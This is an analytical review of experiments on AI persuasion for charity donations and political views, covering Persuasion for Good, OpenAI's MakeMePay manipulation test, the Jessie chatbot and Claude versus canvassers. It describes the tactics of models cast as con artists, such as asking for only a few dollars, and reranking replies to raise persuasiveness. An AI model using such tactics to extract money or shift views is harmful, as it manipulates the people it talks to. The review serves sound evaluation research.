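Song and Wang conclude that ChatGPT usually makes broad arguments while people are more specific and personal. Their evidence is a table with one message from ChatGPT and two from human persuaders in Persuasion for Good. ChatGPT wrote about children in "war-torn countries" and "impoverished communities". One human persuader described growing up with a father addicted to gambling and worrying about having somewhere to live. The other said that even a cent would help.

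That may have been true of the ChatGPT they used, but three messages are too few to establish it, and the researchers didn't measure which messages persuaded anyone. They also didn't include ChatGPT among the systems they scored. A machine can't honestly copy the human advantage they picked out, because it has no father. Persuaders in the November 2026 study are instructed to use a personal story only if it is true, which should rule out most such stories.

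To score their system, Song and Wang trained a program to predict the donation from the persuader's messages alone. It predicted $0.228 for their system, $0.195 for a version of GPT-2 without the strategy selector, and $0.236 for the human persuaders. They describe this as near-human persuasiveness. But the predictions correlated only 0.31 with real donations, even after they excluded gifts above $5. The average squared error was 0.176 and the variance of the donations was 0.166, which implies an R² of about -0.06, slightly worse than guessing the average. The three-cent difference between the two systems is therefore very weak evidence that one is more persuasive.

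Song and Wang acknowledge that they had no human evaluation, which would have been more reliable. In their sample conversation, the system asks, "If you can't donate now, why not now?" and says that donations pay for flights and "warehousing for the kids".

### MakeMePay

OpenAI used a similar game, MakeMePay, to test whether its models could manipulate. One model plays a con artist and another plays the "mark", who has just received $100 and been told to use it rationally. OpenAI published the results in system cards, which describe how it tested a model before release. The Sherwood News article *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models?* describes how the game was used on the o1 models.

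In February 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reported results from 1,000 conversations per model, with GPT-4o always playing the donor. GPT-4.5 got paid most often, in 57% of conversations, by asking for very little, such as "Even just $2 or $3 from the $100". The model behind OpenAI's deep research tool got paid less often but took the most money, 21% of the total available. The model that gets paid most often therefore may not raise the most money, which a charity would usually care about more.

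OpenAI rated GPT-4.5's persuasion risk "medium", but wrote in the same document that it was reconsidering how to assess that risk. The influence operations it had detected often relied on repeated exposure or emotional dependence, neither of which appears in a short game between strangers.

When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini two months later, it moved to a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets which dangerous abilities it tracks. The new version covered biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, but no longer persuasion, so MakeMePay had no direct successor in the framework. Others can still run the game through Inspect's *Make Me Pay*, a version for the UK AI Security Institute's open test suite.

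### Real people with an imaginary $100

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who learn how language models are trained become harder to persuade. The study used real people as persuadees and imaginary money. In December 2025, the team recruited Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed results from 274 of them. Half took a tutorial in which they played a model in training, and half watched a video about the history of AI. Participants were then randomly assigned to one of three tasks.

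In the donation task, 106 people chatted with an agent that was named Jessie, like the 2020 chatbot, and was raising money for Save the Children. Jessie had some of their personal details and could tailor its appeals. Participants were told that they had $100 and that no real money would be deducted, but were asked to behave as they would in a real situation. After six to ten turns, they decided whether to give and how much.

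In the donation task, 41 of the 54 participants who had watched the video (75.9%) gave, compared with 36 of the 52 who had taken the tutorial (69.2%). The margin of error on that difference is about 17 percentage points either way, so the donation task alone doesn't show that the tutorial worked. Across all three tasks, the tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%, which was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.045).

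The people who watched the video were a control group for the tutorial, not for the persuasion, so the experiment can't show how many donations Jessie caused.

The amounts are hard to believe as forecasts of real giving. People who had watched the video gave an average of $47 of their imaginary $100, counting those who gave nothing. The persuadees in the 2019 experiment probably gave about 17% of their actual pay. More than half of the donors in the tutorial group gave the entire $100, which few people would do with their own money after eight minutes with a chatbot.

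Imaginary money is useful for comparing two versions of a conversation, as long as people exaggerate about equally in both. It also let Fan and colleagues run MakeMePay on people without taking anyone's money. But an imaginary donation is more like a promise than a gift, and the 75.9% who made one is close to the 79% who agreed to donate in the 2019 chats. People's opinions of the persuader can't replace a test with real stakes either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants found a model's advice more convincing than a human's, but neither kind of advice changed their donations when the choice had real consequences.

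In the MakeMePay task, 11 of the 34 people who had watched the video paid (32.4%), well below the 57% in OpenAI's test. Fan and colleagues suggest that tests between models may overestimate how easily people are persuaded. That is plausible, but they used a different model from GPT-4.5 as the con artist, warned participants that the agent might try to get their money, and told them not to give it away easily. Those who paid gave $61 on average, so the con artist took about 20% of all the imaginary money. This is almost the same share as OpenAI's most successful model took from GPT-4o, though with only 11 people paying, the match could be a coincidence.

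### Do simulated people respond like real ones?

Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, compared real and simulated people more directly. They gave climate messages to about 1,200 American adults, to simulated copies based on those adults' answers, and to 1,200 simulated people with invented profiles. Some read a fixed text and others chatted with a model for five rounds. After the unpersonalised chat, real people's support for climate policies rose by about 1.4 points on a 100-point scale. The simulated copies moved by 5.0 points and the invented people by 10.1.

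Doudkin and colleagues used 15,000 simulated participants to pick four persuasion strategies, but the strategies that did better in simulation did not do better with real people. They had hoped to use models to choose the best message, which would be possible if models exaggerated every effect equally. The correlation between the simulated and real results was -0.91 for policy support and -0.89 for belief in climate change. With only four strategies, neither correlation is statistically significant, so we shouldn't conclude that the best strategy for models is the worst for people.

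Models also overreact in games about sharing money. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) used a game in which players choose how much of their money to put in a common pot. In experiments with people, making contributions transparent raised them by 6% of the players' money. In the simulations, contributions rose from about 35% to 60%, an increase about four times as large.

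Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, found more mixed results. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, such as a universal basic income, before and after reading Reddit comments. Six models then simulated each person. Given each person's real initial view, five of the six models had no significant average bias in either direction, but their predictions for individuals were typically off by 0.6 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The simulated participants changed their views more often than the real ones did, but by smaller amounts.

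All six models failed when they weren't given people's real initial views. Descriptions of people's demographics and personality didn't consistently help, which is a problem for a benchmark that relies on written personas. The models also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing, and a test of persuaders depends on those predictions.

These studies are about climate change, Reddit comments and a game, so they don't directly test simulated donors to Save the Children. But they give little reason to expect real people to match a simulated donation rate of 95%, or to trust a difference of a few cents between two persuaders. Simulated donors are more useful for finding obvious faults in a persuader, such as invented facts, and for suggesting ideas to test on people, such as not opening with a small request.

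Training a persuader on simulated persuadees is riskier than testing it on them, because the persuader will learn whatever works on the simulation. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) trains one this way, and in its example conversation the persuadee says, "Wow, that's a fantastic opportunity!" Practice with such enthusiastic donors is poor preparation for persuading a retired man who says that pennies matter to him.

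The Persuasion for Good data offer an easy way to check whether simulated donors give more readily than real ones. Researchers could give a model a real persuadee's questionnaire answers and the human persuader's messages, then ask how much it would donate. If about 90% of the simulated persuadees donated, compared with 54% of the real ones, better persuaders couldn't explain the difference, because both groups would have received the same messages.

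## Experiments in which a machine asks people for real money

Testing whether a machine can raise money requires real people who keep whatever they don't donate, because a simulated donor loses nothing by giving. Shi and colleagues ran such a test in 2020 with Jessie, the chatbot they had built from the Persuasion for Good conversations. Jessie predates current language models, so its results are weak evidence of what machines can do now, but they show how hard it is to find out whether people mind being asked by a machine.

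### Jessie, the 2020 chatbot

Jessie used a program to sort each of the user's messages into one of 14 types, such as an agreement to donate or a question about the charity. The program was right 62% of the time after training, and 84% once the researchers added hand-written rules. Jessie then took the next step in a fixed plan. It took its questions from templates and found its appeals by searching the 2019 conversations for messages that human persuaders had typed at a similar point. When a user agreed to donate, Jessie asked for an amount and then asked if they would consider giving more. In the conversation that Shi and colleagues print, this second request raised the promised donation from $1 to $2.

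The 790 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and could donate any part of their $2 payment. The instructions told them that they would talk about a charity and that any donation would come out of that payment. Half saw the name "Jessie" before each of the chatbot's messages, and the other half saw "Jessie (bot)". Shi and colleagues also varied the opening questions. The chatbot asked some people no opening questions. It asked others whether they knew the charity and had given before, or about themselves (for example, whether they had children), or both.

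Overall, 45% of participants gave, compared with 54% in 2019. These rates don't fairly compare Jessie with human persuaders, because the two experiments recruited different people at different times. Shi and colleagues also allowed each person to take part only once and removed careless participants, such as those who typed fewer than 50 words. Jessie's opening questions made no significant difference to giving, which was slightly higher without them.

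The "(bot)" label barely affected what people believed. Of those who saw it, 36.1% thought they were talking to a human, compared with 34.3% of those who saw only "Jessie". Because the two groups' beliefs were so similar, comparing the groups can't show what difference it makes to believe the partner is human.

Shi and colleagues therefore compared people by whether they believed Jessie was human. The odds of donating were about 55% higher among those who did. But people formed this belief during the conversation, and refusing to donate may have led them to think Jessie was a machine. Jessie kept making appeals until the user agreed or it had none left, and one participant recognised it as a chatbot because it "wouldn't take my answer and kept asking repeatedly". Someone who agreed at the first request would never have seen this behaviour.

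The paper also reports that the "(bot)" label reduced donations among people who believed the name they were shown. This analysis excludes about half of the participants and compares people who saw "Jessie" and thought it was human with people who saw "Jessie (bot)" and thought it was a bot. It largely repeats the earlier comparison of beliefs, and random assignment no longer makes the two groups alike.

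People who thought Jessie was human were also more likely to give a different amount than they had promised. Shi and colleagues suggest that people feel less pressure to look generous in front of a machine. If that is right, fewer people would say yes to a chatbot just to be polite, and promises made to a chatbot would be more reliable than those made by the 2019 persuadees.

### Written appeals by models and people

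*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* compared charity appeals written by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with appeals written by people. The appeals were up to 280 characters long and laid out like posts on X, and readers couldn't reply. In two studies, 658 and 642 Americans each read six posts from six cancer research charities. GPT-4.5 had written half of the posts and people the other half, though readers didn't know this. Participants then divided a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities.

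The human writers in the first study were 16 students with training in behavioural science. In the second, 164 ordinary Americans wrote the posts, competing for $10 prizes for the ten most successful. When a post was meant to be personal, these writers addressed someone like themselves.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus given to each post by the model | 14.2% | 13.3% |
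| Share of the bonus given to each post by a person | 12.7% | 10.5% |
| Participants who gave something | 89.8% | 77.3% |

The model's advantage was statistically significant in both studies but worth only 0.15 cents per post in the first and 0.28 cents in the second. In the first study, personalised posts had no significant advantage over generic ones. In the second, posts tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for posts tailored to a different sort of person.

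All six posts competed for the same 10 cents, so a better post could raise more for its charity without increasing the total donated. Participants gave away about 8 cents on average in the first study and 7 in the second, and they might have given just as much after reading six dull posts or none. The studies are reasonable evidence that a model can write a slightly better short appeal than a student or an amateur, but they don't show that its appeals increase giving.

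In *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations*, White, Allen and colleagues (2025) asked 1,952 people to divide $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which charity evaluators rate as one of the most effective in the world. A personalised conversation with a model raised the malaria charity's share by 46.6% compared with a control conversation, and a single message written by a model raised it by 28.7%.

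These are percentage increases, not percentage points. If the control group gave the malaria charity 30 cents, for example, the message would have raised that to about 39 cents and the conversation to about 44. Participants could not keep any of the dollar, so the experiment measured where they sent money that was going to charity anyway. Redirecting a donation may do a lot of good if one charity is much more effective than the other, but it is probably easier than getting someone to give up their own money.

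The model's single message produced about three fifths of the conversation's effect. The 2025 paper attributes the rest to personalisation, while *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, another account of the experiment, attributes it to compelling evidence. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because a conversation differs from a single message in both respects, and is also longer and lets the model answer questions.

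### The £1 experiment

The most direct test of whether a machine can get people to give up money is the last of the four studies in Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of models with experts. The 2,888 people being persuaded were recruited through Prolific. Each had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children, the same charity as in Persuasion for Good.

Some persuadees talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier studies. Others talked to one of 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a British fundraising company. The control group talked to a model about an unrelated topic. The persuasive conversations had a median of five turns and lasted about 10 minutes.

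The researchers chose Save the Children to suit the canvassers, whose company, AppcoUK, had collected £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for cash prizes, so they had much more reason to try hard than the online workers in the 2019 experiment. At that rate, a ten-minute conversation cost over £23 in wages and could raise at most £1.

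Before the chat, everyone rated their support for the charity and their willingness to donate. The analysis adjusted for these answers and for age and political ideology, which makes the estimates more precise. The control group answered the same questions, so they had at least been reminded of the charity before they saw the donation box.

Compared with the control group, the model raised donations by an average of 21.3p per person out of a £1 bonus, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6p. The difference was 14.7p per person, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3p to 18.1p.

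The first version of the paper, from June 2026, reported a smaller gap.

| Extra donation per person | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Model compared with control | 17.2p | 21.3p |
| Canvassers compared with control | 6.4p | 6.6p |
| Model compared with canvassers | 10.8p (6.4p to 15.1p) | 14.7p (11.3p to 18.1p) |

Both versions report 6,923 persuadees across the paper's four studies, so the change probably came from the analysis and not from new participants. In both versions, the model raised clearly more than the canvassers. The canvassers' effect is less certain. In the first version, its confidence interval ran from 0.0p to 12.8p, so they may have raised almost nothing.

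Claude's effect is large by the standards of this research. It raised donations by 21% of the bonus compared with the control group. In 2019, persuadees probably gave about 17% of their pay in total, including what they would have given without being asked. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because people are probably more willing to give away a bonus than pay they have worked for. In Hackenburg and colleagues' petition study, where the models mainly asked for signatures, conversations raised donations by only 4.9% of the bonus.

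### More givers and larger gifts

The first version of the paper reports separately how many people gave and how much donors gave on average. The share of persuadees who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the model than with the canvassers (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 9.5). Among those who gave, the average donation was 12.9p higher (10.0p to 15.8p).

An invented example shows how the share of people who give and the size of their gifts combine. Suppose 55% of the canvassers' persuadees give an average of 50p each, or 27.5p per persuadee. With the model, 61% give an average of 62.9p each, or 38.4p per persuadee. The gap is 10.9p, almost exactly what the first version reported. If we value the extra givers' gifts at 50p each, the six extra givers in every hundred persuadees account for 3p of the gap. The other 8p or so comes from larger gifts.

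The real shares may differ from these, but larger gifts must account for much of the gap. Nobody could donate more than £1, so six extra givers in every hundred could add at most 6p per persuadee. That would leave nearly half of the 10.8p gap unexplained, and a larger share of the 14.7p gap in the latest version.

A study that recorded only whether people gave would have missed much of the model's advantage. Wang and colleagues used this yes-or-no outcome in their 2019 analysis, so a persuasion strategy that doubled every gift without adding donors would have appeared to have no effect.

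The 2019 analysis was also too small to reliably detect the extra givers. If its 252 persuadees were split into two equal groups whose true rates of giving were 55% and 61%, the chance of finding a statistically significant difference would be only about one in six. So despite the weak results for most strategies, the choice of argument could still affect how much money a charity raises.

Shi and colleagues used the yes-or-no outcome with Jessie for a different reason, arguing that the $2 maximum left little room for amounts to vary. Yet the £1 experiment had an even lower maximum, and most of the model's advantage there seems to have come from the amounts people gave. Jessie's request for a larger donation may therefore have raised a fair amount of money that was left out of the main analysis.

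The 12.9p needs careful interpretation because it is a comparison between two groups of givers who are slightly different sorts of people. If the model persuades some reluctant people to give only 10p each, they pull down the average gift, so the model must have raised other people's gifts by more than the average suggests. The total per persuadee avoids this problem because it includes everyone, even those who gave nothing.

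### What might explain the model's success

Hackenburg and colleagues told Claude to use one strategy, which they call "impact efficacy": giving concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves, such as what a particular sum buys for a child. It resembles the 2019 scheme's logical appeal, which had almost no association with giving.

The £1 experiment used a strategy that had worked well in the petition study, but all eight strategies in that study had worked, and the differences between them were small. The experiment gave Claude only one instruction, so it can't show whether Claude would have raised less money by telling sad stories or by asking politely.

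After the conversation, persuadees rated their partner on 14 statements, two for each of seven ways a persuader might prompt a donation. The model scored higher than the canvassers on all 14. The largest gap was for helping persuadees form a concrete plan to give (15.0 points), followed by leading them through a series of small commitments (12.6). The strategy Claude had been told to use came third, with a gap of 10.3 points. People also found the model more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, and thought it made stronger arguments.

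The ratings don't support the conclusion that Claude raised more money because it helped people make plans. People were randomly assigned to talk to Claude or a canvasser, so the ratings do show that Claude made a better impression. But someone who enjoyed the conversation may give high marks for everything, including things their partner barely did. Claude's higher ratings on all 14 statements suggest that something like this happened. People who have decided to give generously may also look back on the conversation more kindly. Either would produce high ratings for planning even if planning had no effect on donations.

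Finding the cause would require testing more versions of the model. Researchers could randomly tell some copies to help people plan and others to avoid it, then compare the money raised. They could also slow the model down. In the same paper's experiments on people's views, coached debaters could match a model limited to human speed and message length. The donation experiment had no slowed-down model, so Claude may have raised more simply because it could write more in ten minutes.

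### Typed chat, small sums and paid participants

Persuading by typing was unfamiliar to the canvassers, whose work depends on speaking to people. They couldn't paste in prepared text or start writing until their partner had replied. Hackenburg and colleagues needed these rules to stop people from using AI-written messages, but they acknowledge that the ban on pasting may have slowed the humans. They also caution that persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts might do better than strangers.

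The experiment therefore shows that the model is the better fundraiser in typed chat, but not that a chatbot would raise more than the same canvassers working door to door. A charity choosing between the two would want to test each where it works best and include the costs. The comparison is much fairer for fundraising that already happens by text message or on a website.

The sums were also tiny. AppcoUK's donors to Save the Children had given an average of £36.50 each, and a good canvasser may have skills that matter only when someone is hesitating over that much money. Facts about what a pound achieves might persuade someone to give a pound but not to donate monthly. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the result may not extend to large or recurring gifts. Even for small gifts, the effect did not clearly last, since they detected none when they offered people a new £1 bonus months later.

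Persuadees earned about £12 an hour, which gave them a reason to keep reading messages they might otherwise have closed. They could end the conversation after the second turn, but most stayed longer. A chatbot on a charity's website would first have to get people to talk to it, and the experiment did not measure how many would.

People in a paid study may also give money to please the researchers. An effect as large as the one de Quidt and colleagues measured for hints would be at most about 6.5p here, which could account for nearly all the money the canvassers raised. The wish to please explains the model's lead over the canvassers much less convincingly, since both groups of persuadees had a partner trying to get them to donate.

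Dropouts don't explain the result either. Only 3.5% of persuadees left before the donation was recorded, and there was no sign that the rate differed between the groups.

### Knowing that a machine is asking

Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell persuadees whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and didn't ask them which they thought it was. This makes the comparison of persuaders cleaner, because any prejudice against machines is less likely to affect it. However, an honest charity would presumably tell people, and in some places the law may require it to. Shi and colleagues note that a California law has required bots to identify themselves in commercial uses since July 2019.

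Research on fundraising letters suggests that the effect might be smaller if people were told about the AI. In *AI helps until you say it does*, Niu, Wang and colleagues tested letters written by AI, by humans, or by one and edited by the other. AI-written and human-written letters raised donations by similar amounts when readers didn't know that AI was involved. When the researchers disclosed it, the increase disappeared, even for letters that a human had written and AI had only edited. If the same happened in conversation, Claude's 21p effect could disappear too.

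Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes a more favourable result. Thomas Talhelm and his co-authors showed 345 people an appeal for a seriously ill girl and gave them 100 tokens each to keep or donate. The tokens were later worth real money. The appeal came from either a human or an AI fundraiser, and participants knew which. It used either the first person ("I lost my home", in the article's example) or the third ("She lost her home").

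| | First person | Third person |
|---|---|---|
| AI fundraiser | 69.8 tokens | 44.8 tokens |
| Human fundraiser | 50.2 tokens | 74.7 tokens |

The best AI appeal raised almost as much as the best human one. Averaged across both styles, the AI label lowered donations by about 5 tokens. Talhelm had expected the AI to raise less when it wrote in the first person, since a machine speaking as a sick child seems strange. He thinks the first person makes the story more moving, and that people are less likely to suspect a machine of selfish motives.

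These differences are surprisingly large. Changing "she" to "I" moved donations by about 25 tokens in either direction, or roughly one standard deviation, judging by the published margins of error. In the study by de Quidt and colleagues, even telling participants that they would be doing the researchers a favour moved behaviour by only about 0.6 standard deviations. The pattern appeared again in a second study about a student in debt, but it vanished in a third when the appeal was for an anonymous group instead of a named person. A charity would be unwise to count on it before other researchers have repeated the work.

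The article also reports that AI messages did worse when the researchers designed them to pass as human. Shi and colleagues similarly found that people were least likely to give when they saw the plain name "Jessie" and suspected a bot. They think people feel uncomfortable when a machine seems to be posing as a person. Jessie also pestered people who refused, which could explain their result just as well, but it can't explain the article's result, because those written appeals were single messages.

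Neither set of written appeals involved a conversation, so they are weak evidence about persuasion by a partner who can answer questions and respond to doubts. *Donations in the digital age*, a registered trial, comes closer. Its participants earn money through a task and then report their donation on a form, to a chatbot or to a person in a live chat, knowing which it is. This tests whether people give less when they report to a machine rather than a person, but not whether a machine can persuade them to give. The obvious next step would be to repeat the £1 experiment and tell a random half of the persuadees, before the first message, that Claude is an AI.

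## Experiments on whether conversation with a model changes views

Most experiments on persuasion by language models measure attitudes instead of donations. Attitude questions add almost nothing to the cost of a survey and can cover any political issue, so these experiments have included tens of thousands of people. Researchers now know much more about what helps a model change stated views than about what helps it raise money.

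### How researchers measure a change of view

In the standard design, participants rate how much they agree with a statement, such as "the UK should raise the minimum wage", from 0 to 100. They then talk with a model instructed to argue for the statement, and rate the statement again. A control group also rates the statement twice, but chats about something unrelated to politics in between. The treatment effect is the difference between the two groups' average second ratings. A 10-point effect could mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that one person in ten moved 100 points and the rest did not move.

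This comparison doesn't need the first rating, but adjusting for it makes the estimate more precise. Most of the differences between people's second ratings come from what they already thought, and the analysis can remove that part. If r is the correlation between the two ratings, adjusting for the first one multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by about

1 - r²

If r is 0.8, this is 0.36, so 360 people with a first rating give about as precise an estimate as 1,000 without one. Donation experiments have no equally good starting measure, because people don't normally also make a donation decision before the conversation.

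The drawback is that the first rating draws attention to the issue. Some people may repeat their first answer to seem consistent, and others may move towards the model's side because they guess what the researchers hope to find.

### What makes a model more persuasive

In the largest study of this kind, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

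Some participants read a fixed 200-word message instead of having a conversation. A message written by GPT-4o moved attitudes by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved attitudes by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 more. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report these gains as 41% and 52%, although for GPT-4o, 2.9 is 48% of 6.1. For both models, the message alone had about two thirds of the conversation's effect. White and colleagues found a similar share, three fifths, when a model steered gifts towards a malaria charity.

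The researchers also randomly assigned the models different instructions. The basic instruction, only to be as persuasive as possible, moved attitudes by 8.3 points. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, the largest effect of the eight strategies. Two methods from psychology did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which ties a policy to values the listener already holds, and deep canvassing, a patient exchange of questions and personal experiences. Because the instructions were random, people's reluctance can't have influenced which strategy was used on them, as it may have done in Persuasion for Good.

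Larger models were modestly more persuasive, with a gain of 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training. Among the strongest models, later training mattered more than size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved attitudes by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version and 10.5 for GPT-4.5, which is thought to be much larger.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues then trained a separate program to predict how much a reply would change someone's view. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's view most. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two openly available models. The smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Restricting access to the largest models would therefore not prevent people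 from misusing persuasive ones. The same method added only 0.6 points on average to commercial models that their developers had already trained extensively.

### Elections and campaign adverts

People may hold firmer views about presidential candidates than about most of the 707 issues. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. They ran experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. In all three, the conversations changed candidate preferences by more than researchers typically find for video adverts.

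In the peer-review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a referee put the effects in a draft at 2 to 3 points out of 100. The draft covered the US election and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. A shift of that size is much smaller than the 8 to 12 points for policy issues, but it could matter in a close race if it reached enough voters and lasted until they voted. Participants knew the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effects did not depend on hiding its purpose.

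The adverts in that comparison came from earlier experiments with different participants. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested an advert and several models in the same experiment. In August 2025, they asked Americans whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. A video advert of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share in favour by 13.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated video, and conversations with four models raised it by 20.3 points on average.

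The ranking was similar on a second issue, the minimum wage, where the effect was 13.6 points for the models and 5.9 for an advert. But a technical fault had left the advert's screen blank, so Chen, Kalla and Le estimated the advert's effect from an earlier study, adjusting for differences between the participants.

These figures look larger than those from the UK study partly because they measure something else. Someone who moves from "neither agree nor disagree" to mild support counts as a convert, though they might have moved only a little on a scale from 0 to 100. The advert was also at a disadvantage because it took less time than the conversation. The chatbot typically wrote 614 words over seven turns, which take several minutes to read and answer. A campaign could show several adverts in that time, and could also reach people who would never agree to chat.

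### Which models persuade most

Chen, Kalla and Le ran a second experiment in November 2025 with 6,157 people and newer models. Each model argued against what the person already thought. Half of the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and the other half used the information instruction that had worked best in the UK study. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of people who took the model's side.

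| Model | All conversations | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Claude came first and Grok last overall, as they had in August, when the Claude model tested was the older Sonnet 4. The estimates are fairly uncertain because the effects varied between issues and between sides. The gap between Claude and Grok is clear on the minimum wage alone (16.7 points against 10.7), but Claude's lead over GPT-5 there (14.5) could be due to chance. The ranking also depends on the instruction, and GPT-5 had the highest estimate of all with the plain one.

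The information instruction gave no advantage overall. It seemed to help Claude and Grok, but it nearly halved GPT-5's effect, and GPT-4.1 had also done worse with it in August. Telling a model to pack in facts therefore doesn't reliably make it more persuasive, even though this was the best of eight strategies for the models of early 2025.

All the models were more persuasive when arguing for the policies than against them. Both policies are more popular with Democrats, so the models may argue better for the left. But only people who opposed a policy heard the case for it, and they may have been easier to persuade.

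### Models against skilled people

A language model can change people's views without being more persuasive than a person. A 2023 meta-analysis (a statistical average of earlier studies) by Huang and Wang found that AI systems were no more persuasive than people, and a 2025 meta-analysis of language models found that they were about as persuasive as people. Newer experiments have found the models more persuasive.

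One reason results differ between studies is that models have improved. An earlier study found no significant difference between Claude 3.5 and human campaign messages. Chen, Kalla and Le used a setting much like that one and found that newer models were more persuasive than campaign adverts. Another reason is the format. If a person and a model each write a single short message, the model can't answer objections or keep supplying new arguments.

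Hackenburg and colleagues gave human persuaders a much better chance of outperforming models than earlier studies had. They used the same chat platform as in their experiment with £1 donations and, as in that experiment, did not tell persuadees whether their partner was a person or a model. The first three of their four studies used the standard before-and-after design, with ten UK policy statements. Conversations lasted a median of six turns and 14 minutes. The researchers instructed the models to provide information.

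The human persuaders came from four groups. The first was 132 ordinary online workers, and the second was the 87 best performers from a four-round tournament that started with 1,154 workers. The third was 56 competitive debaters, all at least semi-finalists in a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The fourth group, in Study 3, was 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The tournament winners, debaters and canvassers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

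| Persuaders | Effect compared with control (points) | Models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The models moved attitudes by about 13 points in this analysis, which pools the three studies, and by about 14 in another that uses only the first two. When the researchers compared the debaters only with the models in the same study, the lead was 6.0 points instead of 4.6.

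Skill evidently matters, since the tournament winners had a larger effect than ordinary workers, though some of that difference may come from better pay and more practice. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two studies, and the highest, 9.9 points, was still far below the models' effect. Because each person had only a few conversations, this method pulls the estimates towards the group average to reduce the influence of luck. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the models' average, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance if every persuader had been as effective as the models.

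The lead appeared on all ten issues, ranging from 3.0 to 9.6 points, and was larger with people who started out disagreeing. Among persuadees who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with a person, depending on the group. Some of them would have changed their answer anyway, but that applies to every group, so the groups can still be compared.

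In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those in which people relied on facts, and the models were still 6.0 points more persuasive. These results do not support the common suspicion that debaters are the wrong opponents because people respond better to warmth and personal stories than to facts.

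### Coaching the debaters and slowing the models

In Study 2, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back, and 43 came. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the persuadee, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

The coached debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval -0.5 to 2.5). The models' lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. The debaters' improvement accounts for about one point of that change, and the rest seems to come from the models doing slightly worse than in Study 1. The study had no uncoached debaters who returned for a second attempt, so even the one point might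 come from practice rather than coaching.

Making the models' replies shorter and slower had a much clearer effect. The elite debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds to write it, while the models averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. In Study 2, some persuadees talked with models that averaged 55 words per reply and waited 92 seconds. These models and the coached debaters both moved attitudes by close to 10 points, with a difference of 0.0 points between them (95% confidence interval -1.7 to 1.6).

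The number of turns doesn't explain this, because conversations with the limited and unlimited models had almost the same number (6.4 and 6.5). But the unlimited models wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, while the limited models wrote about 350 and the coached debaters about 280.

So the models' advantage over the best human persuaders came from writing more and writing faster. The advantage is still real, since nobody who wanted to persuade people would slow a model down, but it is specific to typing. The debaters composed their replies at about 34 words per minute, and people speak several times faster, so a spoken contest could be much closer.

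### Is it the number of claims?

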